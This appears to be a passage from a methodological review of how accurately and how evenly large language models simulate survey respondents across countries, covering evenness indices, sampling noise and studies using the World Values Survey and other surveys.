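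The measure is meant for averages over many questions. A model that happens to match one result exactly would have infinite worth on that question, even if it were inaccurate in general. Bang and colleagues therefore average V and G over a set of questions before dividing. For the two worked examples, the average V is 0.33 and the average G is 0.0325, which gives a worth of 10. Averaging the examples' separate worths of 24 and 4 would have given 14.

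Even this average can mislead someone who needs the answer to a particular question. On older surveys, the best of the 16 models that Bang and colleagues tested was as accurate as a sample of 23 respondents, but a tenth of the questions accounted for half of its squared error. The measure also doesn't capture how answers to different questions are related.

Giving every option an equal share requires no knowledge of the population, but it was worth about 4 respondents across the older surveys, so this is the baseline for a model's worth, rather than zero. The baseline varied with the questions and was 7.3 on the European Social Survey items and 3.5 on the Afrobarometer items. Some of any difference in a model's worth between Europe and Africa may therefore come from the questions asked. Asking the same questions in every country would remove much of this problem, though V would still differ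 with how divided each country is.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) use a different method to answer the question in their title, *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* They generate simulated answers to questions with known human results, then draw a confidence interval around the simulated share, as if the answers came from a random sample of people. With few answers, the interval is wide and usually contains the human result. As the number of answers grows, the interval narrows around the model's figure, and if that figure is wrong, the human result eventually falls outside it. In one illustration, where the true share is 40 percent and the model's is 60 percent, the human result falls outside the interval at around 18 answers.

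Their measure starts from the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals still contain the human result on most questions. They deliberately widen the intervals, so they divide this number by the widening factor to get an effective human sample size. They compare a model to a call centre with a fixed group of people inside, where the answers reflect only that group however often a researcher calls.

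Because this method counts how often the interval misses, not by how much, a few very large errors affect it less than they affect r. Bang and colleagues applied an approximate version to their 16 models. It ranked them much as r did (rank correlation 0.91), but its values were typically a little over half as large as r. With a less strict limit on misses, they were almost twice as large as r. The two methods therefore give similar rankings of models but different numbers of respondents.

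### Indices of evenness

Once each country has an accuracy score, an index can summarise how much the scores differ. Jian and colleagues did this for 59 countries, using 160 questions from the World Values Survey. They divided each country into groups that shared two traits, such as women aged 18 to 24, and calculated 1 − JSD for every group and question. They then averaged the results into one accuracy figure, A, for each country, giving each of 11 topics equal weight.

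They calculated four indices from these figures. The max–min gap is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy, and the min–max ratio is the lowest divided by the highest. The coefficient of variation (CV), which they chose as their main index of representational equality, is the standard deviation of the country accuracies divided by their mean. The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, adds up the absolute differences between all pairs of countries:

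Gini = Σ Σ |A_c − A_d| / (2N × ΣA), with c and d each running over all N countries.

A uniformly poor model would look equal on all four indices, as Jian and colleagues point out. They therefore report average accuracy alongside the CV, and combine the two in a composite score for which lower is better:

composite = √(average JSD × CV).

The composite does not fully solve the problem. The next table compares three imaginary models, each tested in two countries.

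| Index | Accuracies 0.70 and 0.74 | Accuracies 0.90 and 0.94 | Accuracies 0.40 and 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max–min gap | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Min–max ratio | 0.946 | 0.957 | 1 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0 |
| Composite | 0.088 | 0.042 | 0 |

The model with an accuracy of 0.40 in both countries gets a perfect composite score of zero, because the score multiplies average error by the CV, which is zero. No real model is perfectly even, but one that is even enough can still score well however large its average error.

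Something similar happened in the study itself. ChatGLM3-6B, a small Chinese model, had the best (lowest) composite score, 0.096, against 0.113 for GLM-4-9B, a later model from the same family. But GLM-4-9B was more accurate on average, at 0.739 against 0.675. The published gaps and ratios also imply that its least accurate country scored about 0.66, against about 0.62 for ChatGLM3-6B. Choosing the model with the better composite would therefore have lowered accuracy both on average and in the worst country. Anyone who cares about evenness because some populations are simulated badly should also look at the error in the worst countries.

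### Evenness of accuracy or evenness of error?

The CV also depends on whether the researcher measures accuracy or error (1 minus accuracy). In the table, the model with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.94 has a CV of 0.022, so it looks more even than the model with accuracies of 0.70 and 0.74, which has a CV of 0.028. When the same results are measured as errors, the first model looks less even. Its errors of 0.10 and 0.06 have a CV of 0.25, while the second model's errors of 0.30 and 0.26 have a CV of 0.071. The gap between the two values is 0.04 in every case.

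The reversal happens because the CV divides the spread by the average. As a model improves, its average accuracy rises and its average error falls, so the same spread gives a smaller CV for accuracy and a larger one for error. Health economists know this problem well. Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky, in *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables*, give the example of vaccination programmes, which can be judged by the percentage of children vaccinated or the percentage left out. Lambert and Zheng (2011), in *On the consistent measurement of attainment and shortfall inequality*, found that relative measures of inequality can't guarantee the same ranking for attainment as for shortfall.

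It also affects real models, as four of the nine that Jian and colleagues tested show. Multiplying each published CV by average accuracy and dividing by average error gives the CV of error. Ranks among all nine models are in brackets.

| Model | Average accuracy | CV of accuracy | CV of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.675 | 0.029 (most even) | 0.059 (2nd) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.539 | 0.045 (4th) | 0.052 (most even) |
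| GLM-4-9B | 0.739 | 0.049 (7th) | 0.138 (least even) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.055 (least even) | 0.083 (8th) |

Of the nine models, ChatGLM3-6B performs most evenly across countries when evenness is calculated from accuracy, but Qwen2.5-7B does when it is calculated from error. Qwen2.5-7B also had the second-lowest average accuracy.

Neither version is clearly correct. Error seems closer to what a user cares about, since someone studying the worse-simulated country wants to know how much further off the results will be. But ratios of errors become misleading when the errors are tiny. A model with errors of 0.001 and 0.003 in two countries would look extremely uneven, although the difference would hardly matter.

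The gap between the highest and lowest scores and the ordinary standard deviation avoid the reversal because they don't divide by the average. Permanyer and colleagues propose dividing the standard deviation by the largest value it could have at the same average. This measure also gives the same result for accuracy and error. It rates the imaginary model with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.94 as less even than the other, at 0.074 against 0.045, because scores close to the maximum have less room to differ. For most users, the gap in percentage points, together with the error in the worst country, is easier to interpret than any of these ratios.

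### Unevenness that comes from the human data

National surveys are samples, so they add sampling error to the comparison. Suppose exactly half of a group agrees with a statement and the simulation correctly puts the share at 50 percent. If the survey reached only 12 members of the group, the observed share will differ from 50 percent by about 11 points on average, and the simulation will appear to be wrong by that much. With 1,000 members, the average difference is just over 1 point. Averaging over many small groups doesn't remove this effect, because absolute errors are never negative and so can't cancel.

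The same noise makes a model appear to be worth fewer respondents than it is. A model truly worth r respondents appears to be worth 1/(1/r + 1/n) when compared with a survey of n people. If r is 25, the model appears to be worth 24 respondents when compared with a survey of 1,000 people, but only 17 when compared with a subgroup of 50. Bang and colleagues correct for this in their weekly polls and subgroups by subtracting the expected sampling error from G.

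Jian and colleagues kept every group with more than 10 respondents if comparable groups existed in the other countries. Their national samples range from 1,000 people in Chile, Cyprus and Uruguay to 4,018 in Canada. Larger samples estimate human answers more precisely, so Canadians may appear better simulated partly because more of them took the survey. Wang made such comparisons fairer by drawing 685 respondents from each country.

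Noise also exaggerates the differences between countries. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied the indices that developers use to compare a model's performance across social groups. They showed that, on average,

observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the group scores.

If country accuracies have an observed standard deviation of 0.03 and each accuracy has a standard error of 0.02, the true standard deviation is about √(0.03² − 0.02²) = 0.022, roughly a quarter less than the observed value.

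Random error especially inflates the max–min gap because the gap uses only the two most extreme scores. If a model were equally accurate in 59 countries and each score had a standard error of 0.01, the gap would still average about 0.046. With five countries it would average about 0.023, so a study that covers more countries tends to find a larger gap even if nothing else changes.

The mix of questions also affects the results. When Jian and colleagues weighted each question equally instead of each topic, the ranking of models by average accuracy barely changed (rank correlation 0.93), but the ranking by CV changed much more (0.57). A small difference in CV is therefore weak evidence that one model is more even across countries than another, even when the same study clearly shows which model is more accurate.

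The common practice of resampling the data to put a confidence interval around an index doesn't remove the exaggeration, because each resample adds more noise. Lum and colleagues developed a variance estimate that corrects for both the original noise and the noise from resampling. In one of their datasets, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant were no longer significant after the correction. Researchers could also leave out small groups, but Lum and colleagues warn that this may further marginalise people whom the data already cover poorly.

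## Comparing simulated national populations with cross-national surveys

The most direct test of evenness is to give a model questions from an international survey and compare the simulated answer shares with the real ones country by country. If the prompt names a country, the comparison shows how well the model simulates that country; otherwise, it shows whose opinions the model gives by default. A model could give American answers by default and still simulate Egyptians accurately when prompted to, so its default answers are weak evidence about its value for silicon sampling.

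### Early comparisons

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. The researchers gave the questions to one Anthropic chat model, trained mostly on English text and on feedback from North Americans. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the prompt asked how someone from a particular country would respond, the answers moved towards that country's, but sometimes much too far. On whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 percent by default and 73.9 percent when asked how a Russian would respond. In the real survey,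 about 31 percent of Russians and about 31 percent of Americans chose that answer.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) covered 107 countries and territories but used only the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The map places each country on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. The study, later extended to GPT-4o, compared five OpenAI models' positions on the map with those of real countries. When the prompt named no country, all five models resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Naming the country cut GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and improved the match for 71 percent of countries. The distance fell to 0.36 for Jordan but rose to 2.43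 for Finland, so with the country named, GPT-4o simulated Jordanians much better than Finns on these questions.

Qu and Wang (2024), in *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*, used GPT-3.5 to simulate individual World Values Survey respondents in six countries, mainly on whether protecting the environment or growing the economy should come first. They measured agreement between simulated and real answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.239 in the United States, 0.024 in Japan and 0.006 in South Africa. Qu and Wang attribute the gaps mainly to culture, because kappa had a correlation of 0.971 with whether a country was Western, but only two of the six countries were Western. The American result also depended on the personas. In a version limited to Americans who had picked one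 of the two priorities, kappa was 0.270 when the persona described the respondent's environmental attitudes and activities, and zero when it didn't. If those attitudes predict the answer less well in Japan than in the United States, kappa would be lower in Japan even for a model with equally good information about both countries.

### Whose opinions do models give by default?

Later studies confirm that models' answers lean towards the United States when the prompt names no country or culture. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, with a questionnaire based on Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture. Most of the models were closest to the United States. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) had six models state percentages and compared them with 66 countries and regions. All six were closest to the United States.

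*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) had eight models state the percentage of people in each of 66 countries and regions who would choose each answer to 144 World Values Survey questions, then compared these percentages with the real survey results. The alignment score is 1 when the two distributions are identical and falls as the Wasserstein distance between them grows. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, scored highest for the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and lowest for Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788).

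Liu and colleagues used the average of the human answers across all the countries as a baseline. This average fitted most countries better than DeepSeek-R1's answers did, and three of the models, including GPT-3.5, did not beat it for any country. The models also tended to be closer to countries that were close to the average. Chile's high score therefore comes partly from Chileans giving fairly typical answers, and DeepSeek-R1 fitted Chile less well than the average did. Mongolia, which has few people and its own language, also scored well with most models. Liu and colleagues conclude that the amount of text about a country is not enough to predict how closely a model will match it.

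Naming a country in the prompt can narrow the gap between a model's scores for different countries. GPT-5's default answers scored 0.883 for Germany and 0.835 for China, a gap of 0.048. When Liu and colleagues told it to answer as a person from each country, the scores rose to 0.913 and 0.895, a gap of 0.018.

### Nine models in 59 countries

Jian and colleagues ran the most detailed study of how evenly models simulate respondents across countries when the prompt names the country. The previous section explained their accuracy measure and indices. They simulated 2,420 demographic groups in 59 countries, with 34 to 47 groups per country. Each prompt described a member of one group and asked for a single-letter answer to one of 160 World Values Survey questions in English. They recorded the model's probability for each letter instead of generating many answers. Testing one model on every group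 and question takes about 387,000 predictions.

Two checks suggest that these choices had little effect on the results. For four of the models, Jian and colleagues also generated 100 answers per prompt, and the distributions were very similar to those read from the probabilities (average similarity 0.980). Writing the persona in five formats, including a list of traits and a model-written paragraph, changed average accuracy by less than 1.3 percent.

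All nine models are open, so anyone can download them. Their average accuracy ranged from 0.538 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.739 for GLM-4-9B. The coefficient of variation ranged from 0.0286 for ChatGLM3-6B to 0.0546 for Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model tested. GLM-4-9B was the most accurate model but one of the less even ones, scoring about 0.80 in its best country and 0.66 in its worst.

These averages are worse than they look because the measure is lenient. Suppose that people split 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent over four options. Predicting 25 percent for each option requires no knowledge of the population, yet it would score 0.91 (using base-2 logarithms). Putting 100 percent on the most common answer would score 0.69, and putting it on the second most common would score 0.51. This is only a rough guide, because real questions vary in how lopsided the answers are and how many options they have. But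 the models' averages are in the range expected if the models usually put nearly all their probability on one option, and often not the most common one. Some of the error would then come from overconfidence rather than ignorance about the country, and a researcher might reduce that overconfidence by asking for percentages.

### Which countries do models simulate best?

Accuracy was highest for Australia, North America and Europe, and low for countries including Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. Jian and colleagues then compared each country's accuracy with several national statistics, using rank correlations and correcting for the number of tests.

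For most of the model families, accuracy rose with a country's GDP per person, the share of its people who use the internet, and its score on the Global Innovation Index, a ranking published by the UN's intellectual property agency. For almost all the models, accuracy also correlated positively with the World Bank's six indicators of governance, which cover matters such as corruption and the rule of law. On Hofstede's cultural dimensions, accuracy was higher in countries that are more individualist and more indulgent (more accepting of people enjoying themselves), and lower where people more readily accept unequal power.

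These correlations don't show what causes the gaps. Rich countries tend to have more internet users, stronger institutions and more individualist cultures, so all of these statistics could correlate with accuracy even if only one of them affected it. None of them measures how much text about a country the models learned from.

The pattern could also arise if a model gave roughly American answers largely regardless of which country it was told to simulate. Such a model would appear to simulate Canada well and Egypt badly, and its accuracy would correlate with GDP because the countries that resemble the United States are mostly rich. To distinguish this from better knowledge of rich countries, researchers need to measure how much naming each country improves the model's results for it, as Tao and colleagues did. They found that naming Jordan improved GPT-4o's answers a great deal, while naming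 Finland made them worse.

### Iraq and the pull towards American answers

Jian and colleagues looked for this kind of pull in GLM-4-9B's predictions for Iraq. When asked how much they trust their family, more than 95 percent of Iraqis and about 60 percent of Americans answer "trust completely". The model predicted about 40 percent for both countries, an error of about 20 points for the United States and 55 for Iraq.

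On more than half of the other questions, too, the model's prediction for Iraqis was closer to Americans' real answers than to Iraqis' own, especially when the two countries differed sharply. Jian and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to the answers of well-represented countries even when the prompt names another country.

The family question is weak evidence for an American default, since any prediction below about 78 percent would have been closer to the American figure than to the Iraqi one. The comparison over all the questions is stronger, but it includes only two countries, which Jian and colleagues chose because accuracy was high for one and low for the other. A model that predicted the world average for Iraq might produce a similar result. Liu and colleagues favor that explanation for DeepSeek-R1, whose default answers fitted its best-matched countries about equally well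 even though those countries differed from one another. Showing that the default is American would require evidence that the predictions for Iraq are closer to American answers than to, say, Mexican or Polish ones.

Whatever its source, a default answer is least accurate where most people agree on a different one. When forced to choose between freedom and security, 70 percent of Americans choose freedom and 90 percent of Jordanians choose security. Qwen2.5-72B, given the question in English with a Jordanian persona, put 100 percent on freedom. On Jian and colleagues' measure, that prediction scores about 0.24 for Jordan but would score 0.83 for the United States.

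### Are divided countries harder to simulate?

A country might also seem badly simulated because its people differ more from one another. To test this, Jian and colleagues measured how much the answers of groups within each country, such as younger and older women, diverged from the average of those groups. They then correlated this diversity with accuracy for each model. If diverse countries were harder to simulate, the correlations would be negative. The median was 0.13, and seven of the nine correlations were zero or positive, although one was as low as −0.40. Differences between groups therefore don't explain why accuracy is uneven across countries.

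But this check leaves out disagreement within each group. If every group in a country splits 50 to 50 on every question, the country counts as perfectly uniform. Yet a model that puts all its probability on one answer would do badly there, because half of every group gives the other answer. Such a model can also do very badly in a country where people mostly agree if it picks the wrong answer, as the freedom question shows. A better test would compare accuracy with how evenly people's answers split on each question, and separately check whether the model identified the most common answer.

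### The same models on a second survey

Jian and colleagues repeated the baseline test on the four ISSP surveys from 2020 to 2023, on the environment, health, gender and national identity. Only 20 countries took part in all four. The table gives the results for the original survey and the ISSP. A lower coefficient of variation (CV) means more even accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, World Values Survey | Accuracy, ISSP | CV, World Values Survey | CV, ISSP |
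|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 0.739 | 0.737 | 0.049 | 0.042 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.675 | 0.652 | 0.029 | 0.039 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.642 | 0.640 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.628 | 0.632 | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.627 | 0.578 | 0.036 | 0.031 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.623 | 0.565 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.588 | 0.055 | 0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.539 | 0.518 | 0.045 | 0.034 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.538 | 0.470 | 0.053 | 0.042 |

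Accuracy again varied between countries, and the most accurate model was again not the most even. The models' accuracy rankings were almost the same in both surveys (rank correlation 0.95), but their evenness rankings were less similar (0.58). ChatGLM3-6B fell from first to fourth in evenness and Llama-2-7B from third to eighth. Only Qwen2.5-72B's position at the bottom of the evenness ranking seems robust.

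The ISSP results are a weak test of the regional pattern because more than half of the 20 countries are in Europe and none is in Latin America. The replication shows that accuracy is uneven on other questions too, but it can't establish that accuracy is low in the same regions.

### Do the gaps persist in newer models?

The models that Jian and colleagues tested date from 2023 and 2024, and seven of the nine have fewer than 10 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. As of late 2026, they are far behind the leading models. Greater size alone did not make the models more even across countries. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 72-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the two smaller models but less even than either.

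In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (September 2026), Daryani, Bogen and Daepp asked four newer models (Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) for percentages on the ten cultural-map questions in 40 countries. When the prompt named only the country, the average distance between a model's estimate and the country's latest real position was between 0.15 and 0.24. The average country is 0.40 from the centre of their version of the map, so the models were considerably more accurate than a guess that puts every country at the centre.

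Naming the country also improved these models' answers more than it did for older models. It cut the average distance by 61 to 71 percent, compared with 35 percent for GPT-4o in the study by Tao and colleagues. Some of this difference may come from the method, because Daryani and colleagues asked for percentages, whereas Tao and colleagues asked for single answers.

The errors also had a different geographic pattern. Iran had the smallest average error of the 40 countries, at 0.09, and Thailand the largest, at 0.40. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five worst. All three are rich and have high internet use, so they don't fit a simple link between wealth and accuracy. Luther and Brown also found that models had trouble matching Japan and China, even though two of the eight models came from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

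It is too early to conclude that newer models have closed the gap between rich and poor countries. Each position on the map combines average answers to several questions, so errors on different questions can cancel out, and the position doesn't show whether the spread of answers is right. Daryani and colleagues also included only countries that the World Values Survey had covered at least three times since about 1999, which leaves out many of the least-studied countries.

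Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues still found a gap on other World Values Survey questions in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026). They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in ten countries. When the prompt asked for a typical person from a named country, the average answers were more accurate for Britain than for countries such as Ghana, and larger models did not do clearly better than smaller ones. The simulated answers also varied much less than the real ones. However, Abels and colleagues chose the nine countries other than Britain because they lie at the outer edge of the cultural map. If a model shifts its answers for every country towards the middle of the map, its errors will be largest for countries at the edge, whether Ghana or Sweden. The comparison with Britain therefore does not separate the effect of being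 under-represented in the training text from the effect of having unusual opinions.

### Survey results in the training text

Most of the human answers in these studies were public before the models finished training, so a model may have reproduced some of them from its training data. This could make accuracy uneven across countries. If newspapers and researchers write more about the German results than the Ethiopian ones, the training data will contain more about the German results, and the model will seem better at simulating Germans.

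Daryani and colleagues provide some evidence on whether the newer models reproduce memorized survey results. For each of the 36 countries whose values had clearly changed, they checked which survey wave best matched the model's answers when the prompt named no year. The latest wave was the best match in only 36 percent of these countries for Claude Opus 4.8 and 42 percent for GPT-5.5. On average, the best-matching wave was 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest, depending on the model. The models were therefore not simply reproducing the newest published figures, but they may have reproduced older ones, which have had more time to spread through books, articles and websites.

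## Comparing simulated individuals with real respondents in many countries

Language models may have learned published national results from their training text, but are much less likely to have learned how a particular person answered. Several research teams therefore give a model the profile of a real respondent and compare the simulated answer with the one that person gave. This one-to-one matching also ensures that differences in accuracy between countries don't come from simulating the wrong mix of people.

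### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 respondents at random from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey. They turned each person's answers to 46 questions into a profile covering family, work, income, health, values, religion and politics. They gave the profile and the person's country to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, and asked how satisfied the person was with life, from 0 to 10. Each model gave one number per person.

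The profiles included attitudes as well as facts. One example describes a Brazilian woman with a secondary education, a full-time job and good health, who rates her freedom at 7 out of 10. That rating is closely related to life satisfaction and wouldn't appear in census records, so the models had an easier task than they would if they were simulating an unsurveyed country from those records.

For comparison, Pataranutaporn and colleagues fitted a linear regression and a lasso (a regression that drops weak predictors) to 80 percent of the respondents. They tested these and the language models on the remaining 20 percent. Both regressions' predictions were off from people's real scores by 1.37 points on average. GPT-4o mini and Llama were off by 1.57 points and Gemma by 1.80, with Claude in between. The gap between Gemma and the regressions, 0.43 points, is about as large as the effect of unemployment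 or marriage on life satisfaction.

The regressions had a large advantage because they were fitted to about 51,000 real satisfaction scores from the same survey. For someone who wants to simulate an unsurveyed country, a fairer comparison would be a regression fitted to 63 countries and tested on the 64th. Another useful baseline would be the error from predicting the same score, such as 7, for everyone.

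Even with that advantage, the regressions were off by 1.37 points, because people with similar profiles report different levels of satisfaction. So most of the language models' error would probably remain no matter how much they learned about each country.

All the methods were least accurate for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, and most accurate for those who rated them between 6 and 8. Any method that mostly predicts middling scores will show this pattern, but it was strongest in the language models. So a country with many dissatisfied people will tend to have a larger average error, even if the model has learned as much about it as about other countries.

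### Which traits the models misjudge

Pataranutaporn and colleagues fitted the same regression to the real scores and to each model's scores, then compared the weight on each trait to see how the models used the profiles.

The models usually predicted the direction of each effect correctly. They predicted lower satisfaction for unemployed people and people in poor health, but exaggerated both effects. They gave too little weight to income and people's sense of freedom, and too much to education and how important people consider democracy. Among real respondents, education is only weakly linked to life satisfaction after adjusting for income, health and marital status. But *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that every model except Claude predicted much higher satisfaction for better-educated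 people.

The models also linked income to satisfaction in nearly the same way everywhere, although satisfaction actually rises more steeply with income in less developed countries. They therefore understated the importance of income in those countries and overstated it in more developed ones. This is more direct evidence that the models failed to adapt to the country than a difference in average error would be, because average error also depends on how unpredictable each country's people are.

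### Differences between countries almost disappear

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also estimated a fixed effect for each country, which is how much more or less satisfied its people are than Americans with the same traits. Among real respondents, these effects ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points. The models' effects mostly lay between −0.5 and +0.5, and Llama's between −0.2 and +0.2, although every prompt named the country.

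People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were much more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, but the models gave these countries effects near or below zero. Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe had the lowest real effects, but the models placed them only slightly below average.

As with Chile in the study by Liu and colleagues, a country can look well simulated because its people give fairly typical answers. This may be why Pataranutaporn and colleagues list Myanmar with Canada, Germany, Japan and the United States among the countries that Claude represented accurately. The countries each model simulated best and worst also only partly fit a simple link with wealth. GPT-4o mini and Llama made their smallest errors in the Netherlands and their largest in Ethiopia. Claude's errors were also largest in Ethiopia but were smallest in Malaysia, while Gemma was most accurate in Iraq and least accurate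 in Mexico.

### Separating personal traits from the country

A model might make larger errors in a country because many people there belong to groups that it misjudges everywhere, or because it misjudges that country in particular. To separate these possibilities, Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran a regression on the size of the error for each person:

absolute error = part predicted by personal traits + country effect + remainder

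Suppose poor health adds 1 point to the error in every country. If 40 percent of people are in poor health in one country and 10 percent in another, the average error will be 0.3 points higher in the first. The regression assigns this difference to personal traits. The country effect is the difference in error that remains between people with the same traits in different countries.

For all four models, the part predicted by personal traits was smaller in countries with more internet use, higher GDP per person and higher scores on the Human Development Index, a UN measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. It was larger in countries with more unequal incomes. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute this to training text that comes mostly from rich, English-speaking countries.

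But the regression gives each trait the same weight in every country, so this part can differ between countries only because their people's traits differ. It suggests that less developed countries have more people of the kinds that models predict poorly in every country. It doesn't show that a model is less accurate about a Kenyan than about a German with the same income, health and education.

The country effect would be a better test of that, but the published accounts of it conflict. The main text of the journal article describes effects on predicted satisfaction, which became more negative in less developed countries. If that is right, GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama predicted lower satisfaction in those countries, which need not be a mistake. A figure caption and the earlier version of the article instead describe effects on the size of the error. If they are right, the same three models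 made larger errors in less developed countries even for people with the same traits, while Claude showed little such pattern.

### Two experiments on why the models err

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models rely on similarities in wording instead of on how traits relate to life satisfaction in real data. To test this, they invented traits that no survey could have measured. They gave each model fabricated research papers that linked one trait, such as listening to unicorn voices, to higher life satisfaction and another, such as having a dinosaur companion, to lower satisfaction. They then added one of these two traits, or one of five others, to real respondents' profiles. The five others, such as befriending creatures that speak riddles, fell between the two in meaning and didn't appear in the papers.

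Predicted satisfaction changed smoothly along the series in GPT-4o mini and Gemma. Llama's predictions followed the same pattern less consistently, and Claude's changed too little to distinguish from no change. Reversing the papers' conclusions reversed the pattern, and papers about unrelated traits did not produce it.

The experiment shows that some models extend a finding to traits with a similar meaning, but it is weaker evidence about why they misjudge real traits. A person who had read the same papers might also expect hearing messages from mythical beings to have a similar effect to hearing unicorn voices. The experiment also changed only the prompt, whereas the weight a model gives education comes from its training. Claude's results give the explanation some support, since it extended the findings least and was also the exception on education, but this is only one model.

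In the second experiment, Pataranutaporn and colleagues added one sentence to Claude's prompts, stating that sub-Saharan African countries tend to report lower life satisfaction than many other regions. They used 1,000 respondents from each of 14 countries. Without the sentence, Claude predicted that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe would be at least as satisfied as Americans with the same traits. With it, Claude's predictions for all four countries were significantly lower than those for the United States, and its errors for those countries shrank considerably, although it still overestimated satisfaction.

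The low scores of many African countries are well known, so Claude may have learned about them in training without applying that knowledge to individual profiles. The corrective sentence also changed predictions for Latin American and other countries it didn't mention. A researcher can write such a correction only after learning from real data which way the model errs.

### The United States and the Gulf states

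*Beyond WEIRD* (2025) compares people in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates with personas simulated by GPT-4. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The questions were about sustainability, financial literacy and women's employment. The personas matched the real participants on traits such as age, gender, education and employment.

Sayess, Koaik and colleagues give more of the figures in an adapted version, *Generative AI to augment behavioral research*, published by Strategy&, a consultancy in the PwC network. They averaged the human and simulated answers separately for each of 43 variables, then correlated the two sets of averages. The correlation was 0.86 in the United States, 0.75 in the United Arab Emirates and 0.65 in Saudi Arabia.

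These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 43 variables. If we treat the variables as independent, the 95 percent interval for the Emirates runs from about 0.58 to 0.86, so the gap with the United States could be due to chance, though the Saudi gap is less likely to be. The correlations measure whether GPT-4 could tell which statements and behaviours get high average scores. It might do this by knowing what people favour almost everywhere. Although the personas came from individuals, the correlations don't measure whether GPT-4 matched any of them.

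The two versions describe the direction of the errors somewhat differently. *Beyond WEIRD* reports in its abstract that simulated participants tended to be more progressive and financially literate than real ones in all three countries, but less so in the Gulf. Sayess and colleagues report that GPT-4 overestimated support for sustainability among Americans and underestimated it among people in the two Gulf states. Such errors would make Americans look more supportive of sustainability, relative to Saudis, than they are. They suggest that researchers consider leaving non-Western countries out of the prompt, but that would also remove the model's only cue to real national differences.

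They nevertheless recommend simulated participants for early tests of policies in the Gulf. A later study, *Synthetic Policymaking*, is similarly favourable about their use in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, based on models that included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and DeepSeek. The simulated participants ranked policies in nearly the same order as people did, although their answers varied too little. Generic descriptions of a country's people also predicted policy support well, so detailed profiles may not be needed for that purpose. The study included no Western country, so it can't show whether the models simulate Gulf respondents as accurately as Western ones.

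The results were worse in Egypt, which is much poorer than the Gulf states. *Synthetic Participants in Behavioural Scientific Research*, a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, compared 600 people in Egypt and the United States with simulations from GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large 2 and Claude Sonnet 4. The simulations reproduced overall patterns of approval for policies but had limited success in matching individuals' answers. Accuracy was considerably lower in Egypt than in the United States. The amount of detail in the prompt made little difference.

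### Economic preferences in 74 countries

In 2012, the Global Preference Survey measured six preferences among about 80,000 people in 76 countries: willingness to take risks, patience, altruism, trust, willingness to return favours (positive reciprocity) and willingness to punish unfair treatment (negative reciprocity). Respondents rated themselves and also made choices, for example between a sure payment and a lottery, with amounts in local currency.

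*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* describes a simulation of about 70,000 survey respondents in 74 countries. Each persona included only the respondent's age, gender, self-rated cognitive skills, region and country, and the researchers translated the prompts into 42 local languages. Their count of eight models includes GPT-4o mini twice, once with local-language prompts and once with English ones.

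The study left out some of the people who are hardest to simulate. The researchers excluded Morocco because their translation software didn't support Moroccan Arabic, and Cambodia because GPT-3.5 often gave unusable answers in a trial run. In the other countries, they kept only people interviewed in the country's most common survey language. The comparison therefore covers more than 99 percent of the American respondents but only 32 percent of the South Africans and 29 percent of the Rwandans.

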